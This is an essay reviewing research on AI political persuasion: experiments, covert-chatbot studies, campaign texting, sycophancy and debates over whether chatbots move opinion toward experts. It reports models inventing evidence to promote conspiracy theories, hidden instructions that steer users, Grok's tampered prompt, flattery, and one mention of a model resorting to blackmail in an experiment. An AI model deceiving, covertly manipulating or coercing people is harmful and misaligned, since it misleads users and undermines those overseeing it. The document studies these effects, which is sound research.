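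In the first experiment, the researchers used a version of OpenAI's GPT-4o without its safeguards. Belief rose by 13.6 points on a 100-point scale when the AI argued for the theory and fell by 12.1 when it argued against. The difference in size between the two changes was small enough to be due to chance. The ordinary version of GPT-4o was almost as persuasive and rarely refused. One participant's estimate of the chance that the government was spraying chemicals from aircraft to control people's behaviour rose from 49% to 99% after the conversation, then fell to 10% after a second AI conversation corrected the false claims.

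The corrections also left people slightly less convinced of the theory, on average, than when they started. Arguments against a theory moved 16% of people by at least 40 points, compared with 7% when the AI argued in favour. The truth therefore had some advantage in producing large changes of mind, but not in the average change.

In the third experiment, the researchers told the AI to use only accurate claims. It still lowered belief by 11.0 points when it argued against a theory, but raised it by only 4.6 when it argued in favour. In about 15% of the conversations where it was supposed to defend the theory, it didn't, often because its accurate facts led it to argue against the theory. When it did defend the theory, it kept 64% of the ordinary version's effect by choosing true but misleading facts, much as the *Chicago Tribune*'s accurate story about a doctor's death put people off vaccines.

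The fourth experiment compared four newer models. The researchers asked each to argue for the theory and gave it permission to invent evidence.

| Model | Change in belief, in points | Share of its claims that were false |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | 41% |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | 82% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | 89% |
| GPT-5.2 | −14.0 | 4% |

GPT-5.2 mostly ignored the instruction and argued against the theory. Companies can clearly build a model that won't follow such an instruction, but the other three developers hadn't. The share of false claims was about half as large for Claude as for Gemini, and Claude was at least as persuasive, so making more false claims doesn't seem to help much.

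Participants in that experiment also wrote imaginary social media posts before and after the conversation. When the AI argued against a theory, the share of people willing to post in its favour fell by 24 points, and the share willing to post against it rose by 22. People's willingness to post changed much less when the AI argued for the theory, even with the models that raised belief most. People seem to be more careful about what they repeat than about what they privately believe, which would slow the spread of false ideas.

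### Eight weeks of hints

In all of these experiments, the researchers arranged the conversations. Commercial chatbots already talk to hundreds of millions of people a week, and the companies that run them could change their instructions without telling anyone. In May 2025, Musk's chatbot Grok began bringing up a supposed "white genocide" in South Africa in conversations about baseball and sinus treatments. Anyone could see that something was wrong, but a company that wanted to change opinions would presumably be more subtle.

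Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested subtle AI persuasion in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. They built a chatbot service much like ChatGPT and recruited registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota. After four weeks of ordinary use, they randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups for another eight weeks and paid them to have at least ten conversations a week.

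- One group used an ordinary chatbot.
- Another used a chatbot with hidden instructions to argue against the user's own view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject could come up naturally.
- The rest used the ordinary chatbot and then, in the final survey, had one conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their view.

Eight weeks of hints moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, and the single open conversation moved them by 0.36. In a vote on a payment of $1,500 a month, the hints would have changed the result by about 1 percentage point and the open conversation by about 21. The true figure for the hints could be anywhere from −1.6 to 3.7 points.

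The hints had so little effect partly because the topic never came up for 40% of the people using the persuasive chatbot. Velez and colleagues had chosen basic income because it connects with jobs, money and AI, and they expected it to come up for almost everyone. After five weeks, it had come up for only a third. They then added an economic news story to every user's daily digest and put suggested economic questions on the home page, which nearly doubled that share. Even so, the chatbot brought up basic income in only about 3.4% of its conversations.

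This doesn't explain the whole gap. The hidden instructions raised the share of people who heard the chatbot argue its assigned side by 51 percentage points. If the instructions affected only these additional people, the effect on them was about 0.034 / 0.51, or 0.07 standard deviations, still only a fifth of the open conversation's effect. People whose earlier conversations had offered more openings for the subject heard the arguments more than twice as often as others did, but their views moved no further. A typical hint was also 54 words long, compared with 212 in the open conversation, so it contained far less of the information that seems to make AI persuasive.

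The comparison favours the open conversation, however, because the researchers measured its effect straight away. Hackenburg and colleagues found that their AI's effect shrank to about 14% of its original size after several months. If the open conversation's effect faded as much, it would fall from 0.36 to about 0.05. The effect of the hints would presumably fade too, but the absolute gap between the two methods would be much smaller than it looks.

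People with the persuasive chatbot rated it slightly more biased and were slightly less willing to keep using it. Velez and colleagues conclude that a company would have to argue openly to change many minds, which customers and regulators would find easier to spot. They are probably right about a company that changes only its chatbot's instructions, as they did. But a company could also train the model to be more persuasive, which Simon says matters more than making it bigger. And a one-point shift, if real, is larger than the one Fox News seems to have caused before the 2000 election.

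### Outside the experiments

The American midterm elections of November 2026 gave campaigns a chance to try chatbots on real voters. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (2026) describes Ace Parsi, a Democrat running for Congress in West Virginia, who calls himself "personally pretty against AI" but used it to text voters. Companies train these bots to sound like the candidate, according to NPR's *Getting campaign text messages ahead of midterms?* (2026), and people in the business disagree about whether the bots will transform campaigning or just annoy people. Deseret News (2026) reports that one firm, Convos, sends mass texts that recipients can reply to for the rest of the campaign.

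Few people reply to chatbot campaigns. Tadepalli cites one in which 1.7% of the voters who were texted replied to the chatbot, and 10% to 20% of those stayed in the conversation for an hour or more. CMOtech reports a 2% response rate for a campaign of nearly 71,000 texts, based on the seller's own figures. Huxiu's *AI的说服，靠的不是懂你，是把你淹没* (2026), a Chinese summary of a feature in *Science*, reports that only 73 of 8,000 people were willing to talk politics with an AI.

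Suppose a campaign texts 100,000 voters. At Tadepalli's rates, 1,700 reply and between 170 and 340 have a long conversation. If long conversations changed votes as often as the open conversation about basic income changed answers, 21% of the time, the campaign would gain roughly 36 to 71 votes. This estimate is generous, because people who reply to a candidate's texts probably include many supporters. Shorter exchanges might add a few more votes. Simon cites an estimate by Zhongren Chen and colleagues that AI costs $48 to $75 per persuaded voter, including the cost of reaching people, compared with $100 for traditional methods. The saving would help a campaign, but it wouldn't transform an election.

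Tadepalli also argues from the election results. Campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements, about 90% of it by Republicans, yet polls in key races underestimated the Democrats by about four points. This is weak evidence, since Republicans might have done even worse without the advertisements. AI-generated videos also can't reply to anyone, like ordinary advertisements, so their failure is little evidence about chatbots. The low reply rates are a much better argument.

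Foreign propagandists haven't done any better. OpenAI's first report on foreign groups using ChatGPT for propaganda described five operations, and none scored above 2 on a six-point scale of how widely such efforts spread. Tadepalli notes that many had ChatGPT write replies to their own posts because nobody else was replying. But the operations that companies catch may be the clumsiest, and the people behind a successful one would try hard to hide it.

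Researchers in Zurich secretly tested AI persuasion on real people by running AI accounts on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to argue them out of it. Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, reports that the accounts ranked around the 98th percentile of users at changing minds. The accounts also lied freely, with one posing as a rape victim and another as a trauma counsellor. The researchers were rightly criticised for this, but Linch thinks the lying makes the test more realistic, because people who use AI to manipulate others will lie too. However, everyone who posts on that forum is asking for an argument, so the result may not hold for people who aren't. Linch guesses that AI is somewhere between an average person and an average professional at persuasion in the broad sense, which includes building relationships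 and holding a crowd's attention.

### Who is easiest to move?

If elitists are right, education and knowledge should protect people from a persuasive AI. Costello and colleagues looked for this protection in the pooled data from their four experiments. They estimated how far apart an AI could push people by arguing for or against a conspiracy theory. The gap was 17.5 points for the quarter of participants hardest to move and 39.1 points for the quarter easiest to move.

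Education made little difference. Each additional standard deviation of education went with a gap 1.6 points smaller, so a very well-educated person might be about 3 points harder to move than someone with average schooling. Trust in AI and frequent use of it mattered more. Each additional standard deviation of trust went with a gap 5.4 points larger, while frequent users were 4.2 points harder to move. Political views, religion, race and age did not reliably predict how far people moved.

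Hackenburg and colleagues found that the AI's lead over human persuaders was 7.0 points among people who knew relatively little about the issue and 5.4 among people who knew more. The AI was still clearly better than humans at persuading the better informed, though this comparison doesn't measure how much knowledge protects people from AI itself. The AI's lead was statistically significant in 45 of the 49 social, political and psychological groups they examined.

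Strong opinions protected people less than one might expect. In the experiment by Velez and colleagues, the hints' effect didn't depend on how strongly people felt about basic income. The open conversation may have moved people with stronger views somewhat less, but that result depended on how the researchers analysed the data. In the *Nature* experiments, even people with strong party identities moved. Zaller's work suggests why education and interest in politics might help so little. Well-informed people resist a message largely because they can tell which party it comes from, and a chatbot's messages don't come from either party.

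People may also be easier to persuade when they know they are talking to an AI. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes experiments in which people discussed questions such as whether it is better to exercise in the morning or the evening. An AI wrote all the replies, but some participants thought they were talking to a person. Those who knew it was an AI argued back less and were persuaded more. Many apparently saw no point in arguing with something that couldn't change its mind.

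AI persuasion may be fairly easy to counteract. Orchinik and Rand (2026), in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, gave some participants a general warning before a chatbot tried to change their views, and the warning helped protect them. Knowing what a chatbot is trying to do may therefore protect people better than having a degree.

### Open to reasons, or to whoever supplies them?

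These experiments give populists some encouragement. People shifted their views when they got information, and shifted them further when they got more of it, which is roughly what a reasonable person should do. Personal tailoring seems to have added little, so they hadn't simply adopted the view of someone they admired. Stafford's *Language models are persuasive* presents the finding as good news because it means that facts still matter.

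Elitists can answer that people responded to what looked like facts. In Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, the number of accurate claims predicted persuasion less well than the total number of claims. The share of a persuader's claims that were false barely correlated (0.05) with whether people thought their partner had lied. Costello and colleagues' participants rated the AI's arguments as stronger, and the AI as more collaborative, when it was promoting a conspiracy theory. Mercier's open vigilance evidently doesn't work very well against a fluent persuader that can make 37 claims in 15 minutes.

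Hackenburg and colleagues mention several possible reasons why more claims persuade more people. Each claim might add a little evidence, or a longer list might be more likely to include the one argument that matters to a particular person. In either case, people would be responding to reasons. But they might also take a long list as a sign of a strong case without examining the claims, as the fan does when his podcaster sounds well informed. Nobody has yet distinguished between these explanations.

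People in these experiments seem to have reasoned fairly sensibly from information they couldn't check. When people can't check information, whoever supplies it has a large advantage, which will be largest when nobody replies. The person who went from 49% to 99% and then to 10% ended up agreeing with whichever AI had spoken last. If two sides with equally good chatbots compete for the same voter, much of the advantage could cancel out. Stafford describes a pessimistic version in which each side hunts for, misrepresents or invents facts to supply its own chatbots, though he doubts that facts would lose all their value.

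Competition would limit the companies that make the models less. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that even if everyone had equal access to the models, a developer could decide which positions they will and won't argue for. This possibility is the best support AI gives to the claim that whoever controls the technology controls opinion. Voters would still have to talk to the models, though, and the changes in their opinions would have to last.

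### AI companions

People who ignore a text from a candidate may spend hours a day with an AI companion, a chatbot that acts as a friend or partner. The difficulty of getting people's attention was their main protection in the midterms and in Velez and colleagues' experiment, but a companion would already have their attention. It could also wait for the right moment. If someone who had just lost a job talked about it for an hour, an argument about immigration or welfare would seem much less out of place than in a conversation about recipes.

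Trust is another reason to expect larger effects. Hackenburg and colleagues note that their persuaders were strangers, and that text messages between people who know each other can be unusually effective. An assistant that has been right about train times and tax forms for two years has earned some trust, and its user may extend that trust to subjects where it has never been tested. Trusting a doctor about pills is no particular reason to trust the same doctor about elections, but people do so and may well do the same with software.

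Small effects could also add up. Suppose a month of conversations moves someone 2 points and 80% of any shift survives into the next month. The shift would then build towards 2 / (1 − 0.8), or 10 points, and stay there while the conversations continued. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Persuasion Tools* argues that AI also has far more room to improve than human persuaders, because it can use millions of conversations with similar people to learn which approach tends to work.

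The evidence so far gives this only limited support. Velez and colleagues saw no sign in their weekly surveys that the hints' effect was growing, and people who heard more hints didn't move further. People who trusted the chatbot moved somewhat more than those who didn't (0.060 standard deviations against 0.021), but this could be chance. Costello and colleagues found that frequent AI users are harder to move, which suggests that familiarity may make some people more sceptical.

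A companion chatbot could still have a larger effect. The users in Velez and colleagues' study had used their chatbot for only four weeks before the hints began, and they could stop without losing anything they cared about. Someone who thinks of a chatbot as their closest friend may notice that it keeps returning to the same political point, as some of those users did, and keep using it anyway.

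## Do chatbots move the public towards expert opinion?

Most people who discuss politics with a chatbot use an ordinary assistant that hasn't been told to change their minds. If chatbots' answers about topics such as tariffs and vaccines all lean the same way, they could still shift many people's opinions, and some writers think the answers lean towards what experts believe.

### Williams's argument

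Dan Williams argues in *How AI Will Reshape Public Opinion* (March 2026) that chatbots are "technocratising", meaning that they shift influence over opinion towards experts and established institutions. The linguistics blog Language Log credits him with the word in *AI ↔ Social Media?* (2026).

Williams thinks social media did the reverse. He had already argued in *Is Social Media Destroying Democracy* (2025) that the platforms took away editors' and broadcasters' control over which views got a hearing, and so revealed popular beliefs more than they created them. Someone whose opinions no newspaper would print could now see how many people shared them. This account is populist about where opinions come from, since people already held these views. But Williams doesn't rate the views highly, and includes xenophobia, conspiracy theories and quack science among them.

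In his view, chatbots differ partly because AI companies compete to offer expert-level intelligence to everyone, and a product that is partisan or full of errors sells badly and invites lawsuits. Chatbots can also do some things that human experts can't. According to the Ukrainian news site Hvylya, he points out that they can apply encyclopaedic knowledge to one person's peculiar question and keep answering objections without getting tired or rude. A doctor with ten minutes per patient can't do that, and people who feel that an expert is talking down to them may reject good advice.

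Patience and knowledge make a chatbot persuasive whether it argues for expert opinion or against it. In experiments by Costello and colleagues, an AI was about as good at promoting conspiracy theories as at refuting them until the researchers told it to stick to the truth. So the argument that chatbots move the public towards expert opinion depends mainly on the incentives of the companies that make them.

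Williams claims only that chatbots will move the public towards expert opinion "at the margin". Most people pay little attention to politics, and he thinks bringing immigration policy closer to what voters want would do more to reduce right-wing populism than any change in the information they get. He sees chatbots as a commercial version of the intelligence bureaus that Lippmann proposed, with some of the same faults. He says expert opinion is often biased and wrong, and that chatbots might reduce the diversity of opinion in society.

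Condorcet's theorem suggests why the loss of diversity matters. If a million people ask the same assistant a question and believe its answer, they are all wrong whenever it is. Each of them may still be better off if the assistant is right more often than their usual sources.

In *Power to the laypeople!* (2026), the economist Lionel Page expects AI to weaken experts' authority. His example is Didier Raoult, the French scientist who promoted the drug hydroxychloroquine as a treatment for COVID-19. In a television debate, Raoult answered a critic by saying that he was a doctor and a scientist and the critic wasn't. That reply works less well on someone who can ask a chatbot what the trials found. Page and Williams could both be right, because a chatbot can spread what most experts think and still make it harder for any one expert to win an argument by citing credentials.

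### A test with simulated voters

The *Financial Times* journalist John Burn-Murdoch tested the idea in the same month, in *Social media is populist and polarising; AI may be the opposite*. He used tens of thousands of answers to questions about policy and society from the Cooperative Election Study, a large American survey. He had already used these data to show that the radical left and right are over-represented among people who post on social media.

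Burn-Murdoch simulated his users, as the organisational scientist James Rosen-Birch describes in UnHerd (2026). Burn-Murdoch had language models play voters, told half of them what to believe on the basis of the survey, and had them discuss political subjects with the main chatbots. He then averaged each voter's starting opinion with the chatbot's response, weighting them 80% and 20% respectively.

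All the chatbots nudged users away from the most extreme positions. Grok pushed most people slightly towards the centre-right, but pulled conservative hardliners back towards the centre. GPT, Gemini and the Chinese model DeepSeek pushed most people slightly to the left and pulled the far left back. Burn-Murdoch reports that this held even when the chatbots knew a user's politics and could flatter them. The chatbots also almost never agreed that elections had been rigged or that vaccines cause autism, beliefs that are more common among people who post on social media than in the population.

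The averaging makes part of this result nearly inevitable. Suppose that views run from 0 on the far left to 10 on the far right, and that a chatbot's answer is always 4. A user at 10 ends up at 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 4 = 8.8, and a user at 0 ends up at 0.8. Both are now less extreme, and the gap between them has shrunk from 10 to 8. If the chatbot instead flatters users by moving its answer halfway towards their views, it answers 7 to the first user and 2 to the second. They end up at 9.4 and 0.4, which is still closer together than they started. In a calculation like this, a chatbot can drive two opposed users apart only if its answers are more extreme than their views.

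So the test gives useful evidence about where chatbots' answers lie, but very little about how they affect readers. Rosen-Birch adds that Burn-Murdoch justified his weights by citing a study in *Science* of models instructed to persuade people, which is weak evidence about ordinary assistants. He also objects that nobody has shown that when a language model plays a voter, its answers change as a real voter's would. His objection to calling Grok centre-right, when it once called itself "MechaHitler", is weaker, because a chatbot can produce some vile replies and still give centre-right answers on average.

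Other critics object to the word "moderate". *Will AI Revive the Centre?* (2026), a post on the British blog From Arse to Elbow, argues that the survey data exaggerate the differences between Democrats and Republicans, and that the far-left end of the scale is roughly where Barack Obama stands. The blogger reached this view after an exchange with Burn-Murdoch on Bluesky. If the post is right, some of the chart's apparent retreat from the fringe is a move to the right of an ordinary Democratic president.

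Expert opinion is also often far from the centre. Nearly all climate scientists think people are warming the planet, and someone halfway between them and those who deny it is badly misinformed. Burn-Murdoch's phrase "moderate and expert-aligned" therefore combines two results that don't always occur together. The blogger would not accept either moderation or agreement with experts as a guide to the truth, since experts had no good explanation of the 2008 financial crash and some fringe ideas turn out to be correct.

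### What happens to real users

*DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) compared the effect of chatbots on real people's opinions with the effect of deliberative polls, which the political scientist James Fishkin developed. In a deliberative poll, organisers survey a random sample of citizens, then give them balanced briefing materials and have them talk in small groups and question competing experts. Afterwards, the organisers survey them again. The change in their answers shows roughly what the public would think with the time and information to consider a subject properly.

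Hewitt and colleagues took 65 proposals from four American deliberative polls held between 2019 and 2023. The proposals covered taxes and benefits, climate and energy, voting rules, and how chatbots should behave. They randomly assigned 4,088 Americans to one of six models, including GPT-5, Grok 4 and DeepSeek V3.1. Three-quarters discussed one of these subjects with their model, and the rest discussed travel. The researchers instructed the models to act as discussion partners and not to persuade anyone.

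About 44% of those who discussed policy said the conversation had changed their views. Across the 65 proposals, average opinion tended to shift in the same direction as in the deliberative polls. A link that strong would occur by chance only about 2% of the time for the political questions and 1% for the questions about chatbots. The people who had talked about travel showed no such link, so answering the questions twice doesn't explain it.

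This evidence is better than Burn-Murdoch's, and it is encouraging. If chatbots were covertly promoting a party line, their influence probably wouldn't resemble that of a balanced discussion among citizens. But the resemblance is loose, and it doesn't show that people changed their minds for the same reasons. Hewitt and colleagues also point out that experts choose what goes into the briefing materials, so a populist could distrust the standard itself. They left out immigration, the subject that matters most to Williams's claims about right-wing populism, because the facts had changed since the last poll.

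The six models had very similar effects. This fits Williams's expectation that competition will push companies towards the same body of expert knowledge. It also gives some support to his worry about diversity, since a person who asks a second chatbot for another opinion may get mostly the same one.

The chatbot conversations didn't bring people closer together, although Burn-Murdoch's calculation had shown everyone converging. In the deliberative polls, the gap between the average Democrat and the average Republican shrank by 0.31 points on a scale from 0 to 10. After the chatbot conversations it was 0.03 points wider, which is no real change. The spread of opinion among all participants shrank by 0.13 points in the polls but grew by about 0.1 after the chatbot conversations, though that growth wasn't clearly different from the change among people who had discussed travel.

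### Flattery

Hewitt and colleagues suspect, but didn't test, that the models were too agreeable. Chatbots tend to tell users what they want to hear, which researchers call sycophancy. This is partly because companies train models on people's ratings of their answers, and people like answers that match their views. In a deliberative poll, by contrast, a Republican has to listen to Democrats who aren't trying to please her.

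*Large Language Models Polarize Ideologically but Moderate Affectively in Online Political Discourse* (Wang, Anbudurai and colleagues, 2026) compared millions of comments on Reddit's largest political forum from before and after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. The study scored each comment by how closely its words and phrases resembled those of Democrats or Republicans in Congress. After the release, liberal users wrote more liberal comments and conservative users wrote more conservative ones. The average change was enough to move a user from the middle of their own side into its most extreme 30%.

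The shift was concentrated among infrequent commenters, whose writing also showed the most signs of AI help, such as greater length and more predictable wording. Comments probably written with AI help tended to echo the post they were answering. This softened replies to the other side but strengthened replies to the writer's own side, and the second effect was larger. Toxicity on the forum also fell by enough to move a typical comment to around the politest fifth, and it fell even among comments that people had probably written themselves.

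Wang and colleagues can't be certain which comments involved AI, and they measured what people posted, not what they believed. Their score may also reflect style, because a comment polished by a chatbot probably sounds more like a speech in Congress, whatever its author thinks. Even so, the echoing is a problem for Williams, because a person who asks a chatbot to improve her argument gets a better version of what she already thought.

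Flattery also misleads people about how much support their opinions have. By Barnett's reasoning about predictable opinions, a chatbot that agrees with whatever its user says provides no evidence by agreeing, so a user who becomes more confident because it agreed is counting her own opinion twice.

*User Attributes and Political Ideology Shape LLM Receptiveness in Online Political Debates* (2026) reports that several families of models are more willing to adopt the positions of left-leaning users than those of right-leaning users. If that carries over to ordinary use, conservatives hear more disagreement from chatbots than progressives do. Conservatives could fairly call that bias, even if the disagreement sometimes helps them.

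Williams accepts that flattery and personalisation will distort what people hear, but thinks chatbots will still be much more reliable than the sources most people would otherwise use. He is probably right about factual questions, given how seldom the chatbots endorsed claims linking vaccines to autism. His argument is weaker for questions of value, where there is no expert answer to correct the distortion.

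### Who writes the instructions?

The thesis also assumes that companies will keep wanting accurate chatbots. On 14 May 2025, someone at xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, changed the system prompt of the version of Grok that replies to posts on X. A system prompt is the standing instructions a model receives before a user's question. The change caused Grok to post replies about "white genocide" in South Africa for a few hours, according to 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About ‘White Genocide’?* (2025).

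Musk had earlier accused South African politicians of pushing for a genocide of white people, and Grok's reply to one user was that xAI had instructed it to raise the subject, according to SpaceDaily. Chatbots are unreliable about their own instructions, but xAI confirmed that Grok's prompt had been changed to require a particular answer on a political topic. It called the change unauthorised. Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025) quotes the company as saying that someone had got around its review process. xAI promised round-the-clock monitoring and published its prompts. The company had given the same explanation for an incident that February, as The Decoder (2025) noted.

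This episode supports both sides. One person with access changed overnight what a widely used chatbot told everybody, without retraining it. But users noticed at once, and the embarrassed company reversed the change, much as Williams's argument about reputation predicts. A subtler change would have been harder to spot, though the subtle hints in the experiment by Velez and colleagues hardly moved anyone. Publishing prompts reveals only changes to prompts, and *User Attributes and Political Ideology Shape LLM Receptiveness in Online Political Debates* also found that further training on different political material can substantially change which side a model gives way to.

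The philosopher Robin McKenna, in *Sophistry on Steroids?*, thinks there would be a problem even if every company behaved well and every argument were sound. His reasoning goes roughly like this:

1. Most disputed questions have good arguments on several sides, and nobody can think of them all alone.
2. So people depend on a "marketplace of arguments", supplied by friends, universities, newspapers and so on, to give them a fair sample.
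3. AI produces arguments in such quantity that whoever runs it can crowd out everyone else.
4. Only a few companies can afford to build the most capable systems.
5. So a few companies could decide which arguments people meet.

McKenna's argument doesn't require AI to be more persuasive than people, and when he wrote he thought it was only about as persuasive. The third step of his argument is stronger now that AI beats champion debaters. The fourth is weaker than it looks, because anyone with the right hardware can download and run some capable models, including the versions of Llama and DeepSeek that Hewitt and colleagues tested. But the developers shaped those models in training before releasing them, and most people use whatever assistant comes with their phone. The South African columnist Chris Roper (2026), in *Can AI save the integrity of our news systems?*, complains that the public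 has exchanged press owners for AI owners who have even less interest in challenging the powerful.

McKenna is more doubtful about an argument he draws from John Stuart Mill, who thought that people barely understand their opinions if they can't state the case against them. If everyone read summaries, a society might keep its correct conclusions but have nobody left who could defend them. McKenna finds this a little alarmist, since nobody has explained why a summarising machine would make people stop investigating for themselves. But it is the most serious version of the worry about diversity, because it would apply even if the experts were right about everything.

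### If persuasion gets cheap

In *Polarization by Design*, the University of Chicago researcher Nadav Kunievsky (2025) asks what a ruling elite would want the public to think if AI made persuasion easy. In his mathematical model, the elite needs majority support to carry out a policy, and its preference between two policies can change from one period to the next. It can spend resources to shift the share of the public that supports a policy, and big shifts take disproportionately more resources than small ones.

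Suppose, for example, that getting its preferred policy is worth 1 to the elite, and that shifting support by x costs 10x². If 30% of people support the policy, raising support to 50% costs 10 × 0.2² = 0.4, which is less than the policy is worth. The elite stops at 50% because more support would cost more and bring no further benefit.

Now suppose that 70% already support the policy, but there is an even chance that the elite will want the opposite next year. If the elite does nothing now, it has a 50% chance of paying 0.4 next year, an expected cost of 0.2. If it spends 0.04 now to lower support to about 63%, changing its mind next year would cost 10 × 0.133² = 0.18, which adds an expected 0.09 for a total of 0.13. The elite therefore gains by weakening support for a policy it currently favours, which Kunievsky calls a "polarization pull". An evenly divided public is the easiest to steer,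 and the cheaper persuasion is, the faster the elite moves the public towards an even split.

Competition can reverse this, because a rival with opposite aims who takes over next can also easily steer an evenly split public. So the elite in power may prefer to push support so far to one side that winning it back would cost the rival more than the policy is worth. With the costs above, the rival would pay for a shift of up to about 32 points, so support above 82% is safe. If persuasion became ten times cheaper, the rival would pay for a shift of 100 points, and no majority would be safe. In Kunievsky's simulations, both elites go back to dividing the public when persuasion is very cheap.

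Williams and Burn-Murdoch expect AI to draw people together, while Kunievsky expects whoever can steer it to keep them divided. Much of the difference comes from their assumptions. In Kunievsky's model, people never weigh arguments, and their opinions stay wherever the last elite left them. But when Hackenburg and colleagues set AI against champion debaters, most of its effect on people's opinions had faded five to ten months later, which would make shifting opinions in advance a poor strategy. Kunievsky also measures polarisation only by how close the split is to 50–50, so a country could count as maximally polarised over ranked-choice voting even if people disagreed politely. The model is useful for showing what a manipulator would want, but it gives no reason to think that a manipulator would succeed.

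### Two readings of the same facts

Chatbots rarely agree that vaccines cause autism, which would please both elitists and populists. Elitists would say that people who used to copy their beliefs from relatives' posts now copy them from the medical literature, while populists would say that people are getting a clear answer to their question and judging it for themselves.

Elitists and populists would disagree more about a subject the experts got wrong. A chatbot that followed official sources in 2020 would have politely told anyone who asked that the ethnic mix of Britain's child exploitation gangs matched that of the general population. A populist will say that this is what technocratising means. An elitist can reply that the chatbot would have changed its answer after Louise Casey's review came out, and that people who were right about the gangs in 2020 were often wrong about much else.

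The Grok episode is awkward for both elitists and populists. Elitists can cite it as a clear case of misuse, but the person who misused the chatbot was an insider with privileged access, so it is a poor argument for giving insiders more control. Populists who take it as proof that a few companies could change what the country believes have to explain why people who think for themselves would let them.

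The two readings make different predictions about what users will do when a chatbot is wrong. If people weigh what they read, they should resist at least some of its mistakes. Costello and colleagues came closest to testing this, with an AI that could persuade people to believe false conspiracy theories. That result favours the elitist, though the participants were already unsure about those theories and heard only one side.

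## Is the public's opinion of AI its own?

*No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026) compares five surveys of random samples of Americans, and all five found more people negative about AI than positive. In one of them, the Pew Research Center's June 2026 survey, 52% said they were more concerned than excited about AI, 9% said more excited than concerned, and 37% chose the middle answer.

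The public tends to worry about AI, while AI experts are mostly optimistic. An elitist might suspect that the public got its worry from campaigners, headlines or foreign bots. A populist would say that people have looked at a new technology and worked out what it might do to them.

### What the experts think

The fullest comparison is Pew Research Center's *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Pew surveyed 5,410 American adults in August 2024 and 1,013 AI experts between August and October. It drew the experts from lists of authors and presenters at 21 AI conferences.

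| View | Experts | Public |
|---|---|---|
| More excited than concerned about AI in daily life | 47% | 11% |
| More concerned than excited | 15% | 51% |
| AI will be good for the United States over the next 20 years | 56% | 17% |
| AI will benefit me personally | 76% | 24% |
| AI will lead to fewer jobs overall | 39% | 64% |
| AI will lead to fewer jobs for truck drivers | 62% | 33% |
| Highly concerned about people getting inaccurate information from AI | 70% | 66% |
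| More worried that regulation will be too weak than too strong | 56% | about 60% |

The elitist explanation, that people fear what they don't understand, may account for part of the 39-point gap between experts and the public. But the experts all work in the field, and they are divided too. Among them, 63% of men thought AI would be good for the country, compared with 36% of women, a 27-point gap that is more than two-thirds as large. Employers also seem to matter. Among experts at universities, 60% had little or no confidence in companies to develop AI responsibly, compared with 39% of those who work for companies.

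Experts also have more to gain from AI. An AI engineer and a cashier could agree on every fact about AI and still feel differently about it, because it may raise the engineer's salary and end the cashier's job. They probably agree about that threat, since about three-quarters of both experts and the public expected fewer jobs for cashiers.

The experts aren't a random sample of people who know about AI, because Pew could count only those who replied, but that alone is very unlikely to explain a gap this large. The rows on regulation and inaccurate information are just as important, because there the public's views are close to the experts'.

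### Is someone paying for the worry?

In September 2026 President Trump called himself "the Hoax Buster" while attacking people who warn about AI. Basu (2026), in *I am the Hoax Buster*, describes the attack as having become personal. David Sacks, an investor who has advised Trump on AI, took the same position. The latest alarm began when the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from the AI company Anthropic, and Sacks suggested that the resignation was "orchestrated", according to Hallas (2026), in *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players*.

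Some people are paying to spread worry about AI. A Chinese essay on Huxiu reports that the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns about the dangers of AI, put $8 million into a campaign in key states, with advertisements that included a mother talking about her child's suicide. The public relations firm running the campaign looked for builders, teachers, parents and veterans to appear in it. The physicist and video maker Sabine Hossenfelder said that a lobbying group had offered her a high fee to tell her viewers that AI would kill them. She said the script specified which papers to cite and how frightened to look. She refused, but she didn't name the group, so nobody can check who was behind the offer.

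The essay also blames the media and the AI companies. In an Anthropic experiment, a model resorted to blackmail in 96% of runs after the researchers had removed every legitimate alternative, and headlines reported the figure without that condition. Anthropic later warned that AI had crossed a dangerous threshold while selling access to its model to 12 organisations. The company therefore had a motive to talk about danger, but the danger could still be real.

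The claim about foreign bots is the easiest to check. The social network X, whose owner Elon Musk also has companies that run on data centres, announced in September 2026 that it had found a Chinese network of about 200,000 fake accounts, 200 of which were criticising American data centres. According to TNW's *X said Chinese bots fuelled the data centre backlash*, Darren Linvill of Clemson University searched for the posts and found 90, all from January, by at least 59 accounts whose posts nobody had liked or shared. OpenAI had already banned accounts linked to the same campaign, as TechRadar's *OpenAI says suspected fake China-linked accounts tried to sway the debate* describes, so the operation was real. But a University of Pennsylvania survey found that opposition to new local data centres rose 12 points between early spring and August, to 61%, and 90 posts from January that nobody liked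 or shared can't explain that.

### Is someone paying for the enthusiasm?

People who worry about AI make the same accusation against the other side. In *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, Tyler Johnston (2026) of the Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, argues that industry insiders and political groups are promoting the attacks on people who warn about AI. Johnston concedes that many well-funded groups are also trying to spread their message about AI risk. Huxiu's essay reports that Build American AI, which opposes regulation, is backed by more than $140 million in political money and pays creators $5,000 for an optimistic video.

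The most detailed evidence concerns the chip maker Nvidia, which wants to sell more of its products to China. Model Republic's *Hundreds of fake accounts defended Jensen Huang and attacked lawmakers*, another investigation by Johnston, identifies more than 400 apparently fake accounts on X, Bluesky and Reddit. They posed as day traders, a nurse's aide and a pencil-sketch artist. Since November 2025 they had posted thousands of times, mostly against limits on chip exports, and had replied more than 100 times to one former security official who supports those limits. Six accounts defended Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, in nearly the same words. The accounts also backed one side in Sudan's civil war, which suggests that a business with several clients runs them.

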